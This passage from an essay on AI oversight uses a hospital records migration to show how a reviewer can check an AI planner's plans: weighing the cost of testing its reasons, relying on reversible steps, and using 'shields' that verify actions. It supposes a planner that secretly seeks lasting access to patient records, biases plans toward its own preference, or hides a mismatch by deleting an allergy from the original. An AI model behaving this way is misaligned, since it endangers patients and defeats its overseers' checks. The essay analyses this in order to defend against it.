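Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the hospital's planner is seeking lasting access, and that testing its reasons would reveal this half the time. If the misuse of every patient's record would cost $20m, the test is worth $10,000 on average, much more than a day of a technician's time costs. If the planner were booking a table at a restaurant, where a mistake could cost at most $100, the same test would be worth five cents, and the reviewer would only need to see the restaurant, the time and the number of people.

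Small stakes can add up if one planner writes plans for many organisations. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, with some plans a little too expensive and others a little too cheap. But a planner with a consistent preference would push every plan in the same direction. Testing the planner's reasons once on behalf of all its users might then be worthwhile, although it would not be for any single user.

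A reviewer also needs less understanding when she can undo the step. Copying the hospital's records doesn't change the copy the clinics use, so she could reasonably approve step 1 knowing only what it does and who will be able to read the new copy. Deleting the old copy is irreversible, so it deserves much closer attention. But people can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. Clinics might take months to notice a missing allergy, and Plan A deletes the old copy after 14 days. Some steps only look reversible, such as giving someone an account, because closing it later doesn't make them forget the records they have read.

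Finally, less understanding is enough when somebody can state in advance exactly what a good result is and check for it, as mathematicians do when they use Lean to check a proof. A physical system can use a shield, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as a program that verifies that an AI system's actions are safe before they take effect. An AI system that cooled data centres used a shield to stay within safe operating limits. Its operators had to understand the limits, but not why the system chose each setting.

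DeepMind recommends shields against mistakes in particular, along with testing in stages and keeping AI systems out of decisions where a few actions could be catastrophic. Shields can also protect against a planner with bad motives, as long as their limits cover what it might want to do and the planner can't change those limits.

The hospital could build a shield for step 2. A program would accept a repair only if it made the record at the new site identical to the one at the old site, and the planner would have no permission to change the old site. The planner could repair mismatches, but it couldn't remove one by deleting an allergy from the old copy. Its permission to make repairs would have to end with the switch on day 9. After that, the clinics enter new information only at the new site, and copying a record from the old site would erase that information.
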